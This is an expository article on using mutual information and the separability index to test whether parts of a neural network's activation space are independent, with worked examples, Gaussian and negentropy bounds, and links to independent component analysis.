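# Measuring independence between the parts of a neural representation with mutual information

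## Activation vectors, independence and mutual information

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals, want to divide those lists into parts they can study separately. This works best when the parts vary independently over many inputs. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s, measures how dependent two parts are. It is zero when they are independent and grows with the amount of information one gives about the other.

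### Activation vectors and features

A language model such as GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per number, and running the model on many texts produces a cloud of these points, which is the model's representation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

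Researchers hope to find features in the cloud of activation vectors, but they have no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude properties that a protein-folding network has discovered and chemists have not. They prefer a third definition, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, meaning a single coordinate of a layer. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature more formally as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some subset of the inputs, and the feature is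 active on that subset. For example, the value of an integer is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on integer tokens, while the position of a town on the globe is a two-dimensional feature.

Researchers usually treat a one-dimensional feature as a direction in activation space, and the activation vector as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

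### Rotations and subspaces

A feature's direction need not align with a coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose we multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M. The two changes cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same even though the embeddings' coordinates have different values. M could be a rotation, which also preserves distances and angles. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, so in principle its coordinate axes are no more likely to be meaningful than any other directions. This does not hold inside layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, because rotating before applying the function gives a different result from rotating afterwards.

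In practice, the axes of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran pairs of language models on 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of the other, and checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better than a random rotation in all 12 pairs, but worse than the best rotation the researchers found. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares nine separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m, reports that their axes differ, to a first approximation,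 by a random rotation. The gap of 0.02 is compatible with that finding. The original axes carry some information, but probably too little to justify looking for features only along them.

The natural object of study is therefore a subspace, a set of dimensions such as a plane within the full space. To pick one out, researchers rotate the space and then group some of the new coordinates. If R is the rotation and x is the activation vector, the coordinates of Rx can be split into two groups, a and b, which together contain all the information in x. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides a language model's activation space in this way, using a rotation learned from the activations.

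Principal component analysis rotates the coordinate axes so that the first follows the direction in which the cloud of activation vectors varies most, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and the later ones often hardly vary, so researchers use the method to count how many dimensions a representation effectively occupies, or to plot it in two or three dimensions.

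A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. The dictionary typically has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, because networks seem able to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

### Independence and correlation

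Two coordinate groups a and b are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b) for all values of a and b.

Learning b then leaves the probabilities for a unchanged. Engels and colleagues call a feature separable if some rotation brings its distribution into this form, and they suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example. Real latitudes and longitudes are only approximately independent, because nearly all towns south of 50°S are in or near South America, so knowing that a town is that far south greatly narrows its likely longitude.

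Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent, because correlation measures only the linear relationship between two variables. Independent variables with finite variances always have zero correlation, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle, with a = cos θ and b = sin θ, then a, b and their product ab all average to zero by symmetry, so a and b are uncorrelated. Yet b must be 0 when a = 1, and either 1 or −1 when a = 0. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Principal component analysis therefore cannot establish whether two parts are independent, since the coordinates it produces are uncorrelated whatever the shape of the data.

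Independent parts take fewer probabilities to describe. Suppose that a and b can each take ten values. Describing how they vary together takes 99 probabilities, since the hundredth follows from the fact that they sum to one. If a and b are independent, nine probabilities for each are enough. With five such parts, the description takes 45 probabilities if they are independent and 99,999 otherwise. An interpreter can also describe each independent part once, instead of again for every state of the others. Elhage and colleagues regard this kind of decomposability as a requirement for reverse-engineering neural networks, because nobody can keep a whole network in mind at once.

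Neural networks can use fewer dimensions in the same way. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Each token combined one symbol from every process, and nothing in the data marked the division. Each process has a three-dimensional state space. Because the states are normalised, tracking all five processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. After training, about 10 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. A larger network behaved similarly, even though its 480 dimensions left ample room for a joint representation. Since the sequences were built from separate factors, the result shows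 that transformers can discover such structure where it exists, but not how much of it natural text contains.

### Entropy and mutual information

Independence as defined above either holds or does not, and in real activations it almost never holds exactly. A graded measure starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The joint entropy H(A, B) is the same sum taken over all pairs of values. The mutual information of A and B is

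I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

The fraction in the first form is the probability of a pair of values divided by the probability it would have if the variables were independent. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) interprets the second form as the description length saved by describing the two variables together instead of separately. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.

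A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Let A record whether a sentence is a question and B whether it contains the word "you", and suppose that a collection of sentences has these proportions:

| | "you" | no "you" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Not a question | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the two variables were independent, each of the four inner cells would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two cells at 0.4 contribute 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.542, and the two at 0.1 contribute 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.264, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. This is how much knowing the sentence type reduces the uncertainty about "you", from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. The mutual information would be 0 if all four cells were 0.25, and 1 bit if questions always contained "you" and other sentences never did. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give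 the result in nats (1 nat is 1.443 bits). The mutual information here is 0.193 nats.

### How mutual information behaves

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger cite this in *Estimating Mutual Information* as its advantage over the correlation coefficient, which misses any dependence that does not show up in the covariance, such as that between the two coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a circle.

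Mutual information between continuous variables has no upper limit. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, recall that if X is continuous and a second variable is a continuous, non-constant function of it, the mutual information between them is infinite. For example, if the second variable equals X and the range of X is divided into n equally probable bins, knowing the bin of one variable gives the bin of the other. The mutual information between the bins is then log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 bins and 20 bits for about a million, and it grows without limit as n increases. Points that lie exactly on a circle also have infinite mutual information between their two coordinates, because each coordinate determines the other up to its sign.

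This has caused trouble in neural networks, where every layer is normally a fixed function of the input. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that for continuous inputs and several common kinds of network, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite. It warns that an estimate from data then reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true value. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for discrete inputs the value is finite, but in many networks it is a constant that does not depend on the weights. The same problem arises between two groups of coordinates in one activation vector whenever one group determines the other. Sorting the values into bins or adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but the result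 then depends partly on the bin width or the amount of noise. Kraskov and colleagues instead assume that the points come from a smooth joint density.

Any smooth, reversible change of coordinates within a's subspace, such as stretching, bending or rotating, leaves I(a; b) unchanged, and the same is true for b. The choice of units or axes inside a subspace therefore doesn't affect the result. Kraskov and colleagues give a short proof, which is that a change of variable within a multiplies the joint density p(a, b) and the separate density p(a) by the same factor, and this factor cancels in the ratio p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)).

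Mixing the two groups can change their mutual information. Let X and Y be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, so that the four points (±1, ±1) are equally likely and the mutual information is 0. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2. If the coins agree, V is 0 and U is ±√2; if they differ, U is 0 and V is ±√2. Each new coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The pair still has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the mutual information has risen from 0 to 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so it does not reflect this change.

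The original axes of activation vectors are close to arbitrary, so a single value of mutual information describes only one way of dividing the space. A high value may mean that the representation has no independent parts, or only that this division cuts across them. Engels and colleagues therefore take the smallest value over all rotations, which they call the separability index. Huang and Hahn divide the space into many parts at once and look for a rotation that makes the total correlation small. Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two variables.

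## The separability index: the least mutual information over all rotations

A feature that occupies several dimensions may describe one thing that a single number cannot express, such as a position on a circle. Or it may be two simpler features that often appear together. Engels and colleagues designed the separability index to measure how close such a feature is to splitting into two independent ones.

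### The definition

Over the inputs on which it is active, the values of a d-dimensional feature f form a cloud of points with a probability distribution. Engels and colleagues split the cloud with an orthonormal matrix R, which is a rotation that may include a reflection, and a constant vector c:

Rf + c = (a, b).

Here a is the first k coordinates of the result, and b is the remaining d − k. The feature is separable if some choice of R, c and k makes a and b independent. A mixture is a feature made of lower-dimensional features that are never active together. The feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture.

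To allow for degrees of separability, Engels and colleagues define the index as

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where the minimum runs over all rotations R and all sizes k. The shift c drops out, because it does not affect mutual information. A separable feature has an index of 0, and a larger index means that even the best split leaves the two parts dependent.

The same calculation appears in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their linear mixtures, such as a voice and background music picked up by two microphones. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, plots the mutual information of two coordinates against the angle of rotation and finds the angle at which it falls to zero. Engels and colleagues do this for two-dimensional features, stepping through 1,000 angles. Shlens also notes that a rotation leaves the joint entropy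 unchanged, so finding the best axes only requires minimizing the sum of the separate entropies.

### Exact values in two dimensions

Simple shapes illustrate how the index behaves, and their values can be calculated from the entropy formula without any data. The first example is a feature whose points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The joint density is 1, so the joint entropy is 0. With the axes along the sides, the coordinates are independent and their mutual information is 0. After a turn of 45 degrees, each coordinate measures position along a diagonal. Its density is a triangle, highest at the centre and zero at the corners, and its entropy is (1 − ln 2)/2 nats. The mutual information is the sum of the two coordinates' entropies, 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats, or 0.443 bits. The coordinates are now dependent because a point with an extreme value of a lies near a corner,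 so its value of b must be close to zero.

For an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the same method gives

I(θ) = tan θ + 2 ln cos θ nats.

The mutual information is 0.025 bits at 1 degree, 0.21 bits at 10 degrees and 0.37 bits at 22.5 degrees. The correlation is zero at every angle, because a square has the same variance in all directions. Principal component analysis therefore cannot distinguish the directions of the sides from those of the diagonals.

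For points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the joint entropy is ln π and each coordinate has entropy ln π − 1/2. The mutual information is ln π − 1 = 0.145 nats, or 0.209 bits. Rotating the disc leaves it unchanged, so this value is the same for every rotation.

Engels and colleagues report that the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon. Suppose a feature consists of exactly seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon. At most angles the seven points have different values of a, so a determines b and the mutual information is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. If the a axis runs through the centre and one corner, the other six corners form pairs that share a value of a. The points still have seven different values of b, so b determines a, and the mutual information equals the entropy of a, which is now 1.95 bits. It could be lower only if, at the same angle, some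 points shared a value of a and some shared a value of b. That would require two perpendicular lines that each pass through two corners, and a regular heptagon has no such lines.

The months of the year, as twelve equally likely points on a regular polygon, give 3.58 bits at most angles but only 1.58 at the best one, where two points share each coordinate value on both axes. The months have a lower index than the days because of the polygons' symmetry, not because their two dimensions belong together less strongly. For four points, which form a square, the index is 0.

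A line crosses a circle at most twice, so for n equally likely points on a circle, each coordinate has an entropy of at least log₂ n − 1 bits. The index is therefore at least log₂ n − 2 bits, which grows without limit as n increases. A continuous circle without noise has an infinite index. Any thickness makes the index finite, but its value depends heavily on how far the points scatter from the circle. A uniform ring has an index of about 2.5 bits if its thickness is a tenth of its radius and about 5.5 bits if its thickness is a hundredth of its radius.

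The last shape is a rhombus with sides of length 1 that meet at 60 degrees. Each point is the sum of two independent sources, s₁ along the first side and s₂ along the second, both uniform over a range of length 1. If the a axis lies along the first side, b depends only on s₂, but a = s₁ + s₂ cos 60° = s₁ + s₂/2, so a depends on both sources. The mutual information is (cos 60°)/2 = 0.25 nats, or 0.361 bits, and no other rotation gives less.

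No rotation can bring the mutual information between a and b to zero. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) restates a theorem that the directions of independent sources are unique, up to their order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Here the source directions are the sides of the leaning square, which are not perpendicular. A rotation that made a and b independent would give a second, perpendicular set of source directions, which the theorem rules out.

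Whitening, a linear rescaling that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one, removes the obstacle. The variance of the leaning square is three times as large along its long diagonal as along its short one. Whitening makes the two variances equal, which turns the shape back into a true square standing on one corner. Rotating it by 45 degrees then aligns its sides with the axes and brings the mutual information to 0. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of ICA, since it makes the source directions perpendicular and leaves only a rotation to find.

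| Distribution of the points | Separability index (bits) | Highest value at any angle (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform square | 0 | 0.443 |
| Uniform disc | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Seven points on a heptagon | 1.95 | 2.81 |
| Twelve points on a regular polygon | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| Uniform ring, thickness a tenth of the radius | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Circle without noise | infinite | infinite |
| Square leaning to 60 degrees | 0.361 | 0.494 |
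| The same leaning square after whitening | 0 | 0.443 |

In their synthetic examples, Engels and colleagues call features "likely separable" if the index is below half a bit and likely not separable if it is above. By this standard, the disc and the leaning square would pass as separable, although no rotation makes their coordinates independent. The heptagon and the ring would be well above the threshold. The threshold therefore detects strong dependence, such as that in circles, but is too coarse to test for independence. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the index gives a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

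### Why a minimum, and why only active inputs

The index uses the minimum because a feature is, by definition, separable if at least one rotation splits it. An average over all angles would be misleading. The square averages 0.319 bits and the disc 0.209, so the square would appear less separable than the disc even though it splits perfectly.

The minimum measures how close a feature comes to splitting into independent parts, but the axes that achieve it may not be meaningful. Every pair of axes achieves it for the disc, and seven pairs do for the heptagon. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, by Theis, proves that data with no Gaussian independent part can be split into independent, indivisible groups in only one way, apart from the order of the groups and changes of coordinates inside them. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* also sketches a proof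 of uniqueness, with indivisible groups as the key condition. But Theis warns that if the data do not have the form a method assumes, a split into parts that are only as independent as possible may not be unique, and it can depend on the measure and the algorithm. An interpreter should therefore not attach much meaning to the parts a and b when the index is well above zero.

The distribution of a feature covers only the inputs on which it is active, because otherwise the index would mostly measure how often the feature is active. For example, if the square feature is active on 1% of tokens and has the value (0, 0) on the rest, each coordinate shows whether the feature is active. The two coordinates then share 0.081 bits even when the axes are parallel to the square's sides. A disc that is active equally often would score 0.083 bits, so the index would almost fail to distinguish the two shapes.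 A square feature active on half of all tokens would score a full bit.

### More than two dimensions

In two dimensions, a and b have one coordinate each. In d dimensions, a can have any number k of coordinates from 1 to d − 1, but values of k above d/2 repeat the smaller ones with a and b swapped. Rotating the axes within a or within b doesn't change the mutual information, so for each k the search is over the possible subspaces for a, which have k(d − k) degrees of freedom. This gives 1 degree of freedom in two dimensions, 2 in three dimensions and 25 for an even split of ten dimensions.

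The search has to include splits of every size. For example, a four-dimensional feature made of two independent circles in perpendicular planes has an index of 0, which is reached by splitting it into those planes. Splitting off a single coordinate in any direction gives an infinite value, because the other three largely determine it. A search that removed only one dimension at a time would therefore find no independent split. An index of 0 guarantees only that at least one independent split exists, and either part may be divisible again.

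Engels and colleagues avoid the full search when they score features in GPT-2. They project each feature onto the plane of its first and second principal components, then the second and third, and so on up to the fourth and fifth, and average the scores from these planes. They describe the result as a tractable approximation to the definition. The average can be high for a feature like the pair of circles, even though its true index is 0. If the circles differ in size, two of the planes each contain a whole circle and score very high.

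### Rotations and other changes of coordinates

What counts as separable depends on which changes of coordinates the definition allows. If it allowed every reversible change, almost everything would be separable. For any smooth distribution, replacing b with its rank among the points with the same a makes the two coordinates independent.

A high index rules out independent parts in perpendicular subspaces, but it does not rule out independent quantities that combine nonlinearly. On the disc, a point's distance from the centre and its angle are independent, but no rotation of the axes turns them into coordinates, so the index is still 0.209 bits. The circular features in GPT-2 may have a similar structure. Engels and colleagues note that the first principal component of these features is usually an "intensity" that sets the radius of the circle, so the whole shape resembles a cone. Intensity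 and position around the cone could vary independently, and the three-dimensional feature would still have a high index, because the height can be calculated from the radius.

Concentrating on linear changes makes sense because the layers of a network read their input largely through matrix multiplication. A later layer can therefore pick out a linear part of the activation vector directly, whereas extracting a radius or an angle takes further computation. But this reason applies to all invertible linear maps, not only to rotations. In the leaning square, a layer can read s₁ exactly by measuring along the direction perpendicular to the second side, and s₂ by measuring along the direction perpendicular to the first, even though these two directions are not perpendicular to each other.

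Theis considers all invertible matrices, not only rotations, and calls a random vector irreducible if none of them can separate it into independent parts. The leaning square is reducible by his definition but not separable by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

### Features in non-orthogonal directions

This difference matters for neural networks because features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Engels and colleagues' version of the superposition hypothesis accounts for this by describing an activation vector as a sum of many irreducible features that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are independent of one another where they are active together. Two subspaces are nearly perpendicular if the dot product of any two unit vectors, one from each subspace, is at most a small number δ in absolute value.

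In the leaning square, two one-dimensional features have independent, uniform strengths with equal ranges. If the cosine of the angle between their directions is δ, aligning one axis with one feature leaves a mutual information of δ/2 nats. Slight overlaps between such features are harmless, since the index is only 0.013 bits at 89 degrees. It rises to 0.125 bits at 80 degrees and 0.361 bits at 60 degrees, but it can never exceed 0.443 bits, because axes along the square's diagonals give that value whatever the angle between the features.

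Features that are either on or off are more sensitive. If two independent fair coins with values +1 and −1 are stored without noise along perpendicular directions, the index is 0. If the directions are 89 degrees apart, the index is 1 bit. With one axis aligned to the first coin, the second coin slightly shifts the value of a, and without noise this shift is enough to identify the second coin's value. Noise much larger than the shift would hide that value and bring the index back close to 0. The index therefore depends on the size of the overlap relative to the scatter of the points, not on the angle alone.

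The overlap may be large in the cases that Engels and colleagues examine. They group the directions of a sparse autoencoder by the angles between them, so that directions in one group tend to be similar, and then compute the index for each group. In Mistral 7B, where they inspected the groups by eye, they linked two directions only if their cosine was at least 0.5, an angle of at most 60 degrees. Two independent features in the same group could therefore look partly dependent. The researchers normalise the points before computing the index, but they divide by one overall scale, which does not change the angles between the directions.

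Whitening first would correct this error for any linear mixture of two independent sources, and it would keep separable any feature that a rotation can already separate. But it also enlarges the directions in which the points vary least, and in real activations these may contain mostly noise. It is therefore sensible to compute the index both with and without whitening. If a moderate value drops to nearly zero after whitening, the feature probably consists of independent parts in non-orthogonal directions. This check is unnecessary for a Gaussian cloud, since some rotation always separates it.

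### Latitude and longitude

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as their example of a separable feature. The two are active together, so they are not a mixture, but the researchers hesitate to count them as one two-dimensional feature because they assume that latitude and longitude are independent. They do not test this assumption on actual places.

The two coordinates are dependent across real towns, as the far south shows. Rotating the map is unlikely to remove the dependence, because the coasts of the continents do not follow any one pair of perpendicular directions.

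On a smaller scale, a rotation can reduce the mutual information. Italian towns further south tend to lie further east, so their latitudes and longitudes are correlated. Positions along and across the peninsula are closer to independent. The index of such a feature could be low, but the two parts given by the best rotation would not be latitude and longitude.

The choice of places can change the index even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model stores the two map coordinates exactly, at the same scale and in perpendicular directions. Places spread evenly over a square region would give an index of 0, and places spread evenly over a round region would give 0.209 bits. The towns of Iceland, which nearly all lie close to the coast, would form a rough ring and might give a much higher index.

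The index also depends on how the model encodes the coordinates. If the model stored the two coordinates in directions 60 degrees apart, the square region would give 0.361 bits instead of 0. To separate the effect of encoding from that of geography, a researcher can compute the index twice for the same place names, once from the activations and once from the true map coordinates. Any dependence that appears in both comes from geography, and a clear difference between them suggests an effect of how the model stores the coordinates.

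## The Gaussian distribution as the reference point

Every feature whose values follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, or its counterpart in several dimensions) has a separability index of zero. The size of a feature's departure from the Gaussian sets an upper limit on its index.

### Mutual information from the covariance matrix

Apart from its position, a Gaussian distribution depends only on its covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The entropy of a d-dimensional Gaussian is

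h = ½ log [(2πe)ᵈ det S],

where det S, the determinant, is the product of the variances along the principal axes of the cloud. Let S_aa and S_bb be the blocks of S that belong to the coordinate groups a and b. Putting the three entropies into I(a; b) = h(a) + h(b) − h(a, b) gives

I(a; b) = ½ log [ det S_aa det S_bb / det S ].

The powers of 2πe cancel because the dimensions of a and b add up to d.

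For two single coordinates with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.007 bits, 0.5 gives 0.208 bits, and 0.8 gives 0.737 bits (0.511 nats). As ρ approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit.

When a and b have several coordinates each, canonical correlations play the part of ρ. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any direction in a and any direction in b. The second is the highest among directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller group has no dimensions left. If the canonical correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂, …, the mutual information is

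I(a; b) = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

To see why, note that we can whiten a and b separately, then rotate the axes within each group so that every coordinate of a correlates with at most one coordinate of b, all without changing the mutual information. The Gaussian now consists of independent pairs, and each pair contributes one term to the sum. Canonical correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.737 + 0.208 = 0.945 bits. In *Kernel Independent Component Analysis*, Bach and Jordan extend the idea beyond Gaussians by computing canonical correlations between nonlinear functions of the variables, and relate the result to mutual information.

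### Why every Gaussian has an index of zero

Suppose two Gaussian coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Turning the axes by an angle θ changes their variances to 1 + 0.8 sin 2θ and 1 − 0.8 sin 2θ, and their covariance to 0.8 cos 2θ. The determinant of S stays at 0.36, so

I(θ) = ½ log [ (1 − 0.64 sin² 2θ) / 0.36 ].

The mutual information between the two coordinates is 0.737 bits on the original axes, 0.459 bits after the axes are rotated by 22.5 degrees, and 0 after 45 degrees, where the axes lie along the length and width of the cloud.

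The same is true in any number of dimensions. A covariance matrix always has perpendicular principal axes, and rotating to them makes the coordinates uncorrelated. For a Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are independent, so however they are split into two groups, the mutual information between the groups is zero. This is why Engels and colleagues use the normal distribution as their mathematical example of a separable feature.

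An isotropic Gaussian has the same variance in every direction. Its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, which rotation doesn't change, so the mutual information between the parts is zero for every rotation and every split. The index correctly classifies the feature as separable, but the data give no reason to prefer one pair of parts to another.

Independence singles out the principal axes of an elongated Gaussian only if the axes must be perpendicular. Without that restriction, some other linear combinations are independent too. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a and b − 0.8a are independent because their covariance is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A later layer could compute either this pair or the projections onto the principal axes with a matrix multiplication.

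### Negentropy and the upper limit on the index

Negentropy measures how far a distribution is from being Gaussian. It is the entropy of the Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, minus the entropy of the distribution itself:

J(x) = h(Gaussian with the covariance of x) − h(x).

Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Negentropy is the entropy of the Gaussian with the same covariance as a distribution, minus the entropy of the distribution itself. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only for a Gaussian. Invertible linear maps leave it unchanged because they add the same amount to both entropies.

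Replacing each entropy in the definition of mutual information with the Gaussian entropy minus the negentropy gives

I(a; b) = I_G(a; b) + J(a, b) − J(a) − J(b),

where I_G is the Gaussian formula applied to the covariance matrix of the data, whatever their distribution. The first term accounts for correlation, and the other three for the remaining dependence. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, obtains a decomposition of this kind for linear transforms. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, derives the version for single coordinates from a picture with two right-angled triangles. Their shared longest side runs from the true distribution to the Gaussian with independent coordinates. One triangle gets there through the nearest distribution with independent coordinates, and the other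 through the nearest Gaussian.

The decomposition gives an upper limit on the separability index. After a rotation to the principal axes, I_G is zero, so the mutual information is J(a, b) − J(a) − J(b). Since J(a) and J(b) cannot be negative, this is at most J(a, b), which equals the negentropy J(f) of the whole feature. The index is the minimum over all rotations, so it cannot be higher:

S(f) ≤ J(f).

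The disc of radius 1 provides a check. Each of its coordinates has variance 1/4, so the Gaussian with the same covariance has entropy ln(πe/2). The disc's own entropy is ln π, so its negentropy is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats. Each coordinate has negentropy 0.081 nats, so the mutual information is 0.307 − 2 × 0.081 = 0.145 nats. This matches the value found earlier for the disc's index and is below the limit of 0.307 nats.

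The table applies the decomposition to several of the earlier shapes, in bits.

| Feature and axes | I_G(a; b) | J(a, b) | J(a) + J(b) | I(a; b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.8, original axes | 0.737 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 |
| The same Gaussian, turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square, axes along the sides | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0 |
| Square, axes along the diagonals | 0 | 0.509 | 0.067 | 0.443 |
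| Disc, any axes | 0 | 0.443 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Ring, thickness a tenth of the radius | 0 | 3.77 | 1.27 | 2.50 |
| Square leaning to 60 degrees, one axis along a side | 0.161 | 0.509 | 0.310 | 0.361 |
| The same leaning square, axes along the diagonals | 0 | 0.509 | 0.067 | 0.443 |

Negentropy limits how high the index can be, but high negentropy doesn't make a high index likely. The square has a negentropy of half a bit but an index of zero, because all of its departure from the Gaussian comes from the separate distributions along its two sides.

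The leaning square shows that a rotation that removes correlation does not always minimize mutual information. When the axes lie along the square's diagonals, its coordinates are uncorrelated but share 0.443 bits. When one axis lies along a side, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.45 but share only 0.361 bits, because the individual coordinates are further from Gaussian.

### Where the Gaussian formula goes wrong

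For non-Gaussian data, I_G can be lower or higher than the true mutual information. It is still a tempting substitute because the covariance matrix is easy to compute, even in hundreds of dimensions.

I_G is too low when two variables are dependent but uncorrelated. For example, the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a circle are uncorrelated, so I_G is zero even though their mutual information is infinite.

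With discrete variables, I_G can be too high. Two identical coin flips have a correlation of 1, which makes I_G infinite, but their true mutual information is 1 bit. In the earlier table of questions and the word "you", the correlation is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.322 bits instead of the correct 0.278.

Continuous variables can behave the same way. Suppose two coordinates both record one coin flip as +1 or −1, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise is too small to hide the result of the flip, so the coordinates share 1 bit. Their correlation is 0.990, so the formula gives 2.83 bits. This is too high because the formula counts agreement along a continuous range, but the coordinates agree only on which of two clusters the point belongs to. A network that encodes yes-or-no properties in several directions could easily produce such data.

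If a and b each have a Gaussian distribution, the terms J(a) and J(b) in the decomposition are zero. The mutual information is then I_G + J(a, b), so I_G is a lower bound on it. Without Gaussian marginals (the separate distributions of a and b), this is not guaranteed.

For two single coordinates, an analyst can make the marginals Gaussian by replacing each value with the Gaussian quantile for its rank. This change is reversible within each coordinate, so it preserves the mutual information. For the noisy coin flips, it lowers the correlation to 2/π ≈ 0.637 and I_G to 0.375 bits, which is below the true value of 1 bit. For the circle, the formula still gives zero, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound.

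### Independent component analysis

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which removes only correlation and always returns perpendicular directions. Many ICA methods start with whitening. If the data have mean m and covariance S, the whitened vector is S^(−1/2)(x − m), where S^(−1/2) rescales each principal axis to variance 1. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that only a rotation then remains to be found. If x is a linear mixture of independent sources with variance 1, the whitened data and the sources both have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the matrix that connects them must preserve lengths and angles.

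Whitened data stay uncorrelated under every rotation, so I_G remains zero and

I(a; b) = J(f) − J(a) − J(b).

J(f) does not depend on the rotation, so making the parts as independent as possible is the same as making them as non-Gaussian as possible. In the square, a coordinate along a side has a uniform distribution, with a negentropy of 0.255 bits. A coordinate along a diagonal adds two independent uniform variables and has a negentropy of only 0.033 bits. Mixtures of independent sources are usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, and ICA reverses the mixing by looking for directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

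An algorithm that only seeks the best axes can therefore ignore J(f), just as it can ignore the joint entropy. Cardoso points out that this removes the hardest term to estimate, since J(f) requires a density in many dimensions. He also notes that whitening first loses some statistical efficiency, because it gives decorrelation absolute priority, whereas mutual information gives equal weight to decorrelation and non-Gaussianity.

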